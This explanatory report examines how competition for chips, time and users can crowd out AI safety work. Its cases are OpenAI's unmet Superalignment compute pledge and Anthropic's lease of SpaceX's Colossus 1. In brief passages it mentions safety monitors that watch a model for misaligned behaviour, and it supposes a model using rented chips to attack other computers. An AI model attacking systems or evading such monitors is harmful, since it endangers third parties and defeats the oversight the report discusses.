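# How faster AI deployment displaces safety-checked practice on shared compute and platforms

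## What is shared, and how a faster developer gains from it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. They compete for customers and also for limited supplies of chips, outside testers, and the online services that carry their models to users. If one developer ships sooner because it checks less, it can take a larger share of these supplies and leave less for a developer that checks first. The same thing can happen inside one company, where the team that tests a model and the team that builds the next one want the same machines. Whether this happens, and how much safety work it displaces, varies a good deal from case to case.

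### Terms

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. Developers use it to train models, run experiments and serve users (inference). *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic 1.2 million. Both estimates have wide margins of error. The two companies own very little of this hardware and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

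A shared resource is something several teams or companies draw on, so that more for one can mean less for another. The number of chips is nearly fixed in any one month, so someone has to wait, although supply grows fast enough that everyone may get more over a year (OpenAI's compute about quadrupled in 2025). The supplier may also be a rival. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), drawing on the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it.

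Deployment means making a model available for use, either by the public or inside the company that built it. A safety check is any test, review or safeguard that a developer has to complete before it trains a model further or deploys it. Displacement happens when a safer practice loses resources, users or adherence because a faster one competes for the same thing. A practice loses adherence when people stop following it, even if nobody has taken away any chips or customers.

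### What a safety check costs

Safety work takes up some of a developer's chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as a public measure of AI development and gave the company's own figures. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, as did 12 percent of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic called these figures conservative because when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. The figures also cover only one week and rest on best-effort labels.

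Safeguards keep using chips after a model is released. Anthropic screens what users type into Claude and what Claude answers with classifiers, smaller models that look for forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates their cost by multiplying the number of tokens (units of text) each classifier reads and writes by Anthropic's list price for a model of that size, then comparing the total with the price of running the guarded model. An early version added 23.7 percent to the cost of inference and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, according to *Exstill* (2026). A later version uses about 1 percent of compute. The design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) saves money by running the expensive classifier only on content that a cheaper one has flagged. OpenAI, however, says the compute cost is significant for the monitoring it runs on its Astra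 model, which checks for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers.

Safety work and product development also draw on the same staff and money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists data collection, system testing, research into social effects and sometimes new technical research among the costs of careful development. The same money and staff could have gone into building a less constrained product sooner. How much this disadvantages the careful developer depends on how much being first is worth.

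Delay is the effect of safety work that rivals can see. A test that takes three weeks delays a release by three weeks unless the developer planned for it. Safety work may also make the finished service slower or narrower. Askell and her colleagues give the examples of a speed limit on a self-driving car and a company that refuses to build a lucrative kind of facial recognition. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has delayed releases and initially limited who could use a model so that safety measures could keep up (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

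### Four channels

Displacement can work through the allocation of compute, through time, through users who switch, and through imitation.

Allocation is the most direct of these, since compute tends to go to the work that earns the most. For example, a company short of chips moves some from a safety experiment to a coding product with customers waiting. Gan, an economist, models a developer that divides its chips among serving customers, capability research and safety research, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says customers want more compute than it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

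Safety teams often compete for chips less with service to paying customers than with development of the next model, which earns nothing yet but may earn a great deal. At most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference, though the split was roughly even a year later. In Gan's illustrative scenario, moving one percentage point of a company's compute from capability research to safety delays the end of an 18-month development period by 0.11 months, about three days. That delay is small, if one accepts the scenario's assumptions, but a company that believes its rivals are days behind may still refuse it.

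The time channel applies when a finished model still has to be tested before release. For example, a developer plans four weeks of testing, a rival announces a stronger model in the second week, and the developer releases in the third. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe competitors' announcements cutting planned evaluations short in this way. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes a slower version, in which staff under commercial pressure come to treat an evaluation that might delay a release as friction, and every release that passes without disaster makes it harder to argue for a stricter test next time. Both accounts describe a pressure, but showing that it changed a particular release requires dates for what the developer planned, what it did, and what the rival did in between.

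Some users switch to whatever model is newest or cheapest. For example, a business that reaches several developers' models through one account can move its software to a new model on release day, while another developer is still testing an equally good one. Leads at the frontier are short, and Epoch AI infers from this that a company cannot hold a market advantage for long without better models or service. Anthropic's results show some sign of this. Its revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, slow by its own standards, and the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mainly to a period when its models were weaker relative to rivals'. The same post mentions users' objections to data retention and a possible seasonal dip, so this evidence is suggestive at most, and it concerns model quality more than testing.

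Developers can imitate a faster rival even if they share no chips or customers with it. For example, one developer halves its testing period, and two others that were content with the longer one halve theirs. Askell and colleagues describe how a company that invests less in safety moves faster and improves its expected place in the race, which lowers everyone else's expected place and gives them a reason to cut as well. Once all have cut, each is roughly where it started in the race, but with a riskier product than it wanted. Economists call this a collective action problem, because everyone would do better if all maintained their safety investment, but each expects to gain by cutting its own. Later theorists have worked out when such races arise. Companies can cooperate by maintaining an acceptable level of safety work while still competing over everything else.

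### An example with invented figures

In this example with invented figures, two developers, Quick and Careful, finish equally good models on the same day every 12 weeks. Quick releases each model immediately, while Careful first tests its model for three weeks, using separate staff and chips so that work on its next model can continue. For three of every 12 weeks, therefore, Quick is the only one of the two with its new model on the market.

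Suppose customers spend 100 a week in total. If they all buy the newest model, and split evenly when both developers' new models are on sale, Quick earns 100 a week for three weeks and 50 a week for nine, or 750 per cycle. Careful earns nothing for three weeks and 50 a week for nine, or 450. Few markets respond that strongly to new releases. If only a fifth of the spending follows each release and the rest stays evenly divided, Quick earns 630 and Careful 570.

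Now let the money buy compute. Quick's 750 is a quarter more than the 600 that an even split would have brought. Suppose Quick turns this into a quarter more research compute, while Careful keeps what it had. Research does not speed up by a quarter, because more chips bring diminishing returns. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so that

$$\text{new cycle} = \frac{12}{\sqrt{1.25}} \approx 10.7 \text{ weeks}.$$

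Careful still needs 12 weeks to build and three to test. Even if Quick buys no more chips, its next release comes 4.3 weeks before Careful's instead of three, and the one after that comes 5.5 weeks before. Quick also earns more from the longer lead, which can pay for more chips.

The size of the lead depends heavily on the assumption that pace rises with the square root of compute. If pace rose in proportion to compute, the first lead would grow to 5.4 weeks; with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, it would reach only 3.8. New chips also take time to arrive. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so a developer that wants to spend this quarter's income on next quarter's research has to find someone with spare chips. On the other hand, the example favors Careful by giving its testers their own machines. If testing held up work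 on the next model, each cycle would take Careful 15 weeks, and it would fall a further three weeks behind each time.

The income gap closes if enough customers pay for reliability. Suppose some customers buy only tested models and stay with Careful's previous one during the three weeks of testing, while the rest buy the newest model as before. If the loyal customers account for 20% of spending, both developers earn 600, and Quick's head start gives it no income advantage. At 40%, Careful earns 750 and Quick 450, the reverse of the first result.

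All of this assumes that customers know which model the developer tested. Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers can judge the safety of a complex AI system, much as airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and buyers who cannot judge safety have no reason to pay for it.

### Telling displacement from ordinary competition

Companies hurry for many reasons, and most hurry harms no safety check. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses a broad definition of "competitive dynamics": developers or states race to build and deploy AI for advantage, and so raise the risk of releasing unsafe systems. Under that definition the race itself is the risk. Displacement is narrower, and a claim of it needs evidence of two things:

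- A developer dropped a safety check, shortened it, or starved it of something it needs, such as chips, testers, or the users it should protect.
- The change had a link to a rival's speed.

Several kinds of evidence can link a company's decision to a competitor. The company may say it acted because of a competitor, which is good evidence, though blaming rivals is also more flattering than admitting neglect. A record of chips or testers moving from one job to another is even better evidence. Timing alone is weak evidence, because in a crowded field some rival has nearly always just released something.

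GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is an example that fails the test. OpenAI trained it on less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks the company probably passed up a larger training effort because of strong market pressure. The link to rivals is plausible, but the step OpenAI shortened was training, so this is ordinary competition. A price war is also ordinary competition, and mostly good for buyers. Anthropic now spends far less on its classifiers, but that fails the test too, because the savings came from better engineering and the classifiers still run. A smaller safety budget is therefore weak evidence without some measure of what the budget bought.

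The cases that follow must meet both conditions, and some may well fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition does not always reduce safety and that its effects must be established in each setting, because liability, coordination and the value of a reliable product can all change the outcome.

Safer practice can also win. A company that enters a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Drug companies also race to market, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Askell and her co-authors think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers make them bear more of the cost of their failures. The commercial evidence in AI is harder to interpret. Anthropic says it has held back releases for safety, yet its revenue in the first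 half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said businesses want models they can easily control and understand. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and customers may simply have liked the models. Still, growth on that scale is evidence against the idea that any delay for safety is commercially fatal.

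## Compute inside one company: OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a research team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team was to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, for future systems much smarter than any person. OpenAI said it had no way to control such a system and wanted to find one within four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it promised an unusually large amount of computing power for this work, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

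The team expected to need that much because it planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human expert, then run many copies of it. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) asked Leike why OpenAI chose 20% instead of 5% or 80%. Leike said the number had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but a much larger one would have made people doubt whether the company could still train frontier models. He said "secured to date" covered all the chips OpenAI could already use and those it had ordered. He did not commit to keeping the proportion at 20% as more arrived, though he was optimistic that the team could get more chips if it had a good use for them.

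Some people immediately objected that a fifth of the compute secured by 2023 might look small beside what OpenAI would have later. Wiblin relayed this objection to Leike when he interviewed him for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with earlier investment in alignment, and that it was far more than a threefold increase. He also said the compute was for the alignment problem and not necessarily for his Superalignment team, since another team might use most of the chips to scale up a method his team had developed.

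### What the team received

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever announced in May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike resigned a few days later. Leike wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

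*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune the following week, gives the fullest account of the missing compute. Its sources, about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, said OpenAI never set the 20% aside. The team instead got a much smaller amount through the ordinary compute budget, which executives reset every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

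These sources were anonymous, and people whose team has just lost its leaders and its budget may have grievances. They also had reasons to keep quiet, including a fear of losing their shares in the company. Leike confirmed part of the story under his own name when he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", though he gave no figure. The team's repeated requests for chips, which were refused, also weaken the explanation that it used little compute because it had little to run. A slow start would otherwise have been unsurprising, since Leike had told Wiblin in 2023 that no existing alignment method was really ready to run at scale.

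Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Both accounts can be true, but if the shortage began in July, the board fight and Sutskever's absence cannot fully explain it.

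In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its resources at between 1 and 2 percent of OpenAI's compute (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*). One researcher added that most of this was on the company's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. According to the article, when Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike called the team "a pretty effective retention tool". Tech Brew gives the same 1 to 2 percent but takes it from the New Yorker article, so it isn't independent support. The four people may also overlap with Fortune's six. OpenAI has published no usage records to check the figure against, so it is best read as a consistent recollection among insiders.

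### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI disputed one part of the New Yorker passage, the researchers' belief that the company was saving its better chips for work that made money. The quoted text does not show OpenAI denying the 1 to 2 percent figure. The company gave a fuller defense in the summer of 2024, about what the 20 percent was for.

Five senators had written to Altman that July or shortly before, asking whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company would keep the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Altman posted the next day that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV reported.

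This defense is partly right. In 2023 OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute. Leike said much the same that summer. The share that Superalignment received therefore does not by itself prove a broken promise. However, OpenAI also described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. By August 2024 the same 20% covered safety work of every kind. A company that screens millions of conversations for abuse could reach 20% much more easily under this broader definition, without giving any more compute to the research it had announced.

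### How a safety team loses an allocation round

In an allocation round, teams say how much compute they want and what for, the requests exceed the supply, and a few executives decide which teams get less than they asked for. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 100 units of compute for the quarter and its teams ask for 130. The product team wants 40 to serve customers, the teams building the next model want 60, long-term safety research wants 20, and other research wants 10.

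If the executives cut the product team to 30 units, the service slows down and customers complain that week. If they cut the next model to 45, the same work takes a third longer and the launch slips. Halving the safety team's request delays a paper. The executives may therefore give the first two groups 95 units and leave 5 for everyone else, even if they all think safety research is important, because that causes the fewest problems this quarter. Three months later they face the same choice. A four-year promise makes it easier to postpone the safety work, since each refusal still leaves time to catch up.

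Superalignment had particularly little leverage to get compute because no release depended on its results. A team that has to approve a model before launch can delay the launch if it lacks chips. Superalignment researched systems that did not exist yet, while other teams handled the safety of ChatGPT, so OpenAI could refuse it compute and still ship on time. This case is therefore about denying compute to safety research, and the reports do not show that OpenAI skipped a check on any particular model.

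OpenAI could probably have met its 20 percent pledge, but it would have been expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. OpenAI could have set aside a fifth of its research compute without canceling any final runs, but its other researchers would have tried fewer ideas, and later models would probably have come more slowly.

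The size of the slowdown depends on the returns to compute. In Gan's scenario, each percentage point of compute moved to safety causes about three days' delay. At that rate, closing the gap of roughly 18 points between the reported 1 to 2 percent and the pledged 20 percent would cause a delay of about two months. The delay would probably be longer, because each further point taken from a shrinking research budget does more harm. This estimate is rough because the scenario does not describe OpenAI in 2023, but two months is long enough for a company to worry about a rival.

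Kahn names no competitor whose release led OpenAI to refuse a request for compute, and his sources talked about OpenAI's own product launches and internal politics. The researchers' belief about the better chips, which OpenAI disputes, suggests that paid products displaced safety research inside the company. Pressure from other companies could plausibly explain why OpenAI wanted those products quickly, but nobody has documented it in this case.

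### What the wording was worth

Suppose that executives had approved every request up to the promised amount. The share would still have shrunk, because "secured to date" fixed the amount in July 2023 while the company kept buying chips. If total compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, a fixed amount that begins as a share $s_0$ of the total falls after $t$ years to

$$s(t) = \frac{s_0}{g^t}.$$

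The result also depends on what "over the next four years" meant. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year for a total of 20%. The table treats both as shares of the 2023 compute and converts them to shares of the growing total.

| Years after the pledge | 20% each year, total triples yearly | 20% each year, total quadruples yearly | 5% each year, total triples yearly |
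|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Yearly tripling is an assumption. OpenAI's compute about quadrupled in 2025, so tripling understates that year's growth, but growth in 2023 and 2024 may have been different. Such estimates are also rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch's researchers often infer this from electricity capacity and spending.

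If half the compute that OpenAI had "secured" in July 2023 was chips still on order, the pledged 20% equaled 40% of what the company was running. Every later figure in the 20% columns would then double, which would delay the decline by less than a year.

The same formula helps interpret the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent. With yearly tripling, a full 20% of the 2023 compute would still have been about 8% of the total in May 2024, when the team closed, so growth alone cannot explain the figure on the more generous reading. On the 5% reading, the share would have been about 2% by then, and OpenAI could argue that it was close to meeting its promise. Kahn's source mentioned an even looser possibility, 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. Such a delay would reduce the share of its compute that OpenAI had to give up. If it gave 1.5% of the 2023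 compute in each of the first three years, it would have to provide the remaining 15.5% in the fourth, but its total compute would by then be 27 times as large, so this would take up less than 0.6% of the company's chips.

Leike answered the objection in 2023 by saying that a fixed amount can still be a lot of compute. He had a point. OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on research and inference compute in 2024, so 1 to 2 percent would have been worth $70 million to $140 million a year, a great deal for 25 people. But some alignment research has to be done on the newest models, which tend to cost more to run. If a new model costs ten times as much per answer, the same budget buys a tenth as many test answers. Kahn reports that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

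### Google in 2026

Disputes over chips also arise where safety is not at issue. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, describes Google researchers as fiercely divided over which projects should get compute. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a leading AI researcher. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's compute in favor of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. The article does not say he left because of the cut, though readers could infer it.

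People familiar with the matter also told the Journal that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory DeepMind until August 2026, had expressed frustration at how little compute went to long-term research. Sergey Brin, a Google cofounder, sometimes overrode the formal allocation process and moved chips to projects he thought important. These accounts concern research in general, and the article does not suggest that Google took compute from safety work.

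Superalignment's trouble at OpenAI could have come from hostility to safety work in particular, or from a general tendency for long-term research to lose out when chips are short. In the second case, distant results and a lack of income would be enough to explain it. The Google case also shows how much a decision can depend on one powerful person, who may help a long-term project as easily as harm it. Superalignment had a powerful supporter in Sutskever until November 2023.

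Owning the hardware doesn't settle these disputes either. Epoch AI notes that much of Google's compute is unavailable to DeepMind because Google rents it to other firms or uses it elsewhere. A lab inside a rich company may compete for chips with its parent's paying customers, including rival AI developers.

### Making such a pledge hold

A company could keep the safety team's share from shrinking by promising a percentage of its current compute. A team with 20% of the chips this year would then have 20% next year, however many the company bought. But the team might not be able to use them all. If the company's compute tripled every year, the team's would be 27 times as large after three years, and Leike told Filan in 2023 that his team might need much less than the original amount. A company that had to use up the full 20% might run wasteful experiments or relabel other work as safety. A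 better promise would entitle the team to up to a fixed share of current compute and let it return whatever it did not want to the common pool. The promise should also count processing power instead of the number of chips, or the company could fulfill it with its oldest machines.

Someone must have the power to claim the pledged compute. Superalignment had two named leaders, one of them a cofounder, and the arrangement worked only as long as the cofounder had influence. A more durable arrangement would give the owner of the safety budget control over it, so that executives had to ask for the chips back, and would name a successor in case the owner left. After the resignations, OpenAI instead folded the researchers into its broader research arm, Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Researchers who sit with the teams building new models may find it easier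 to study those models, but a separate safety budget is harder to defend without a separate safety group.

Publishing compute usage would let outsiders notice a shortfall before the people affected resigned. Denain and Wu say that companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute, and that their best source has been filings for stock market listings. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute in such filings, but the analysis of those filings has no separate figure for safety. Anthropic's figure of about 6 percent for one week can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20 percent, because Anthropic's covers only research compute, while OpenAI promised a share of all its compute, including what customers use. A quarterly series covering every week would be more useful than a figure for one week, because a company can choose a good week or happen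 to have one.

Outside verification could check whether the compute a company labels as safety work is used for that purpose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes the model both better behaved and easier to sell. Leike's earlier alignment team worked on the method, and after ChatGPT succeeded it became a product effort that, he told Filan, probably involved more than a hundred people at OpenAI. If a developer counts all such training as safety work, it can report a large share while long-term research gets almost nothing. An auditor with access to the records of which jobs ran on which chips could classify a random sample independently and compare the result with the company's figure. Executives would still control future allocations, unless the company had signed a binding commitment or a government had imposed one on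 it and its rivals.

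## Compute leased from a rival: Anthropic and SpaceX's Colossus 1

Anthropic has had to ask a competitor for computing capacity, much as OpenAI's safety researchers had to ask their own executives for chips. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, from Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX had absorbed xAI, whose chatbot, Grok, competes with Anthropic's Claude.

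Colossus 1 holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and provides over 300 megawatts of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates its capacity at about 300,000 H100 equivalents. That was nearly half of the compute xAI was using at the end of 2025, and equal to about a quarter of what Anthropic was using.

### Why the two companies agreed

Anthropic had more customers than its chips could serve. It capped how much subscribers could use Claude in any five-hour period, but its service still failed often. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* put the recent availability of its core services at around 99.1%, which amounts to almost 80 hours of downtime a year. Hindustan Times traces the shortage to the unexpected success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Tom Brown, an Anthropic cofounder, visited Musk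 in late March to arrange the lease. Amodei also asked Meta for chips, but Meta declined for the time being.

Musk had more chips than he needed. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that Grok was earning less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion. SpaceX had already paid for the building and was about to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to want a large tenant. According to Musk, his company had by then moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. It may not have had much choice. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centers.

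Anthropic's gain therefore probably did Grok little harm. The one hint of harm is that the night before the announcement, xAI gave customers about two weeks' notice that it was shutting down several older Grok models. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wondered whether xAI had been running them at Colossus 1, but he was only raising a question about the timing. If anything, the lease moved compute toward a developer that says it delays releases for safety, although Anthropic first used the new capacity to raise its customers' usage limits.

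### How long the lease lasts

SpaceX disclosed the price on May 20, when it filed to sell shares. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). When SpaceX filed, the agreements also covered part of Colossus 2, for a total of about 325,000 chips. Either company could end them with 90 days' notice.

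A week later Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years. He said the lease ran for 180 days, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* put six months' rent at no more than $7.5 billion, a sixth of the figure investors had just read. SpaceX then amended its filing to say that neither side could give notice during the first three months, as Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported.

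The amended filing and Musk's post are consistent if by 180 days he meant three months without an exit plus 90 days' notice. Read literally, his post gives Anthropic another three months.

| Account of the terms | Monthly price at full capacity | When either side can first give notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX filing, May 2026 | $1.25 billion | At any time | 90 days after notice |
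| Musk's post, read literally | Not stated | Early November 2026 | About the end of January 2027 |
| SpaceX's amended filing, June 2026 | $1.25 billion | About August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic filing, October 2026 | About $3.1 billion | January and March 2027, for two agreements | Between April and June 2027 |

The short notice period also helped SpaceX respond to its regulator. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission had asked why the company had not published the contracts, which it would have to do if its business substantially depended on them. SpaceX replied that a right to leave on 90 days' notice was inconsistent with such dependence, and that it could easily find other customers for the chips (Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Musk's emphasis on the short term therefore doesn't prove that he planned to use the right to leave.

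The 180 days, counted from the announcement, ended at the beginning of November 2026, and the lease continued. By then the companies had already replaced its terms. According to Anthropic's October prospectus, the company agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX compute into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it, which Anthropic expected in December. The new terms moved the earliest date for giving notice to 2027 but kept the 90-day exit, so Anthropic could end up spending less than $120.5 billion.

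Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) describes an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts, posted on X on November 11, according to which the contract would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. A week later he said that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, more than four times the total capacity SpaceX aimed to have by the end of October. Anthropic has announced no such order, as IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* points out, and SpaceX has good reason to talk up demand for capacity it leases out.

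### If SpaceX needs the chips

Musk has given two possible reasons for taking the compute back, one of them commercial. In the May posts he promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but added that SpaceX might need the compute back if it became "super tight" (Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic from SpaceX’s Data Center*). The contract allows this, since after the initial period SpaceX can end it with 90 days' notice and without giving a reason.

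Here a faster rival could displace a more careful one. Suppose SpaceX decides in March 2027 to rush out a new Grok model and gives notice on both agreements. Anthropic would then have three months to find other chips or do less, and its executives would have to choose between serving customers, developing the next model and doing safety research. SpaceX would be most eager to reclaim the chips during a shortage, when Anthropic would find it hardest to replace them. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the SpaceX agreements can end before much of Anthropic's replacement capacity arrives. Of $213.8 billion in further arrangements that are conditional or that one side can terminate, Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion to fall due by the end of September 2027.

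Such a decision would also cost SpaceX revenue. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Musk also expects SpaceX to have at least 13 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2027, up from 1.7 in September 2026. If he gets anywhere near that, he should have less need for the capacity Anthropic leases. But SpaceX told its regulator that other customers would readily take the chips, so the loss of rent might not last long.

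Anthropic's larger suppliers present a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Most of its contracts with them are noncancelable, which protects it from suddenly losing compute but means it has to pay whether or not it uses the chips. That could make caution more expensive, because a company that holds back a model for three weeks of testing keeps paying rent on the chips it reserved to serve that model. The chips can run older models or research in the meantime, so the cost of waiting is some fraction of the rent. Anthropic now plans to lease data centers through partners who do not compete with it, partly to depend less on companies that do.

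### If SpaceX says Claude is harmful

The other reason is about safety. On the day of the announcement or soon after, Musk wrote that SpaceX could take the chips back if an Anthropic model engaged in "actions that harm humanity". The press release did not mention this condition, and Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract does.

Even if it does, the right may add little. Neither side can cancel during the initial period, and afterward SpaceX can leave for any reason after waiting 90 days. A safety condition therefore matters only if it lets SpaceX act during the initial period or without the 90-day wait. That could be valuable in an emergency, such as a model using the rented chips to attack other computers, but SpaceX could also use the right to seriously harm a competitor.

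Musk has not published a test for "harm humanity" or named anyone to apply it. Willison assumes that Musk himself would decide, and calls this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Musk's opinion of the company has changed quickly. In February 2026 he wrote that Claude hated several groups of people and was "misanthropic and evil" (IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*). Three months later, after spending time with Anthropic's senior staff, he said he was impressed. He may have learned something in those meetings, but Anthropic had also become his tenant, which gave him a reason to approve of it. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years and attributed the remaining risk to Musk's history of changing his mind.

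A supplier's safety condition has some advantages. The supplier can cut off access faster than a court or regulator can act, and if it trains its own models, it may understand the danger better than most. It would also give up a third of its revenue by cutting off the customer, which gives it a reason not to make a false accusation.

A cautious tenant might not rely on SpaceX to judge harm fairly. SpaceX has a reason to overlook real harm when chips are plentiful and the rent matters, and a reason to find harm in an ordinary failure when it wants the chips for Grok. Anthropic's prospectus cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of unintended results from AI that acts autonomously, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. SpaceX kept expanding the lease through October. That may have been the right decision, but without a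 written standard, outsiders can't tell whether SpaceX judged the incidents harmless or never considered them.

A fairer condition would define the harm in advance and let an independent assessor decide whether it had happened. Anthropic would get a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was immediate. The contract should also bar SpaceX from using the reclaimed chips for its own models, at least for a time. Otherwise SpaceX could profit from accusing Anthropic of harm, and the compute might go to a developer that does less safety checking.

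### Smaller tenants

Anthropic had the money and standing to negotiate with Musk, but smaller companies are left with the computing capacity that large buyers haven't taken. Startups could once rent a cluster of chips from Amazon without a long commitment. As frontier developers took up the available supply, cloud companies began to require contracts of several years, often with as much as 30% paid upfront, Hindustan Times reports. Some also want a guarantor who will pay if the startup can't. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

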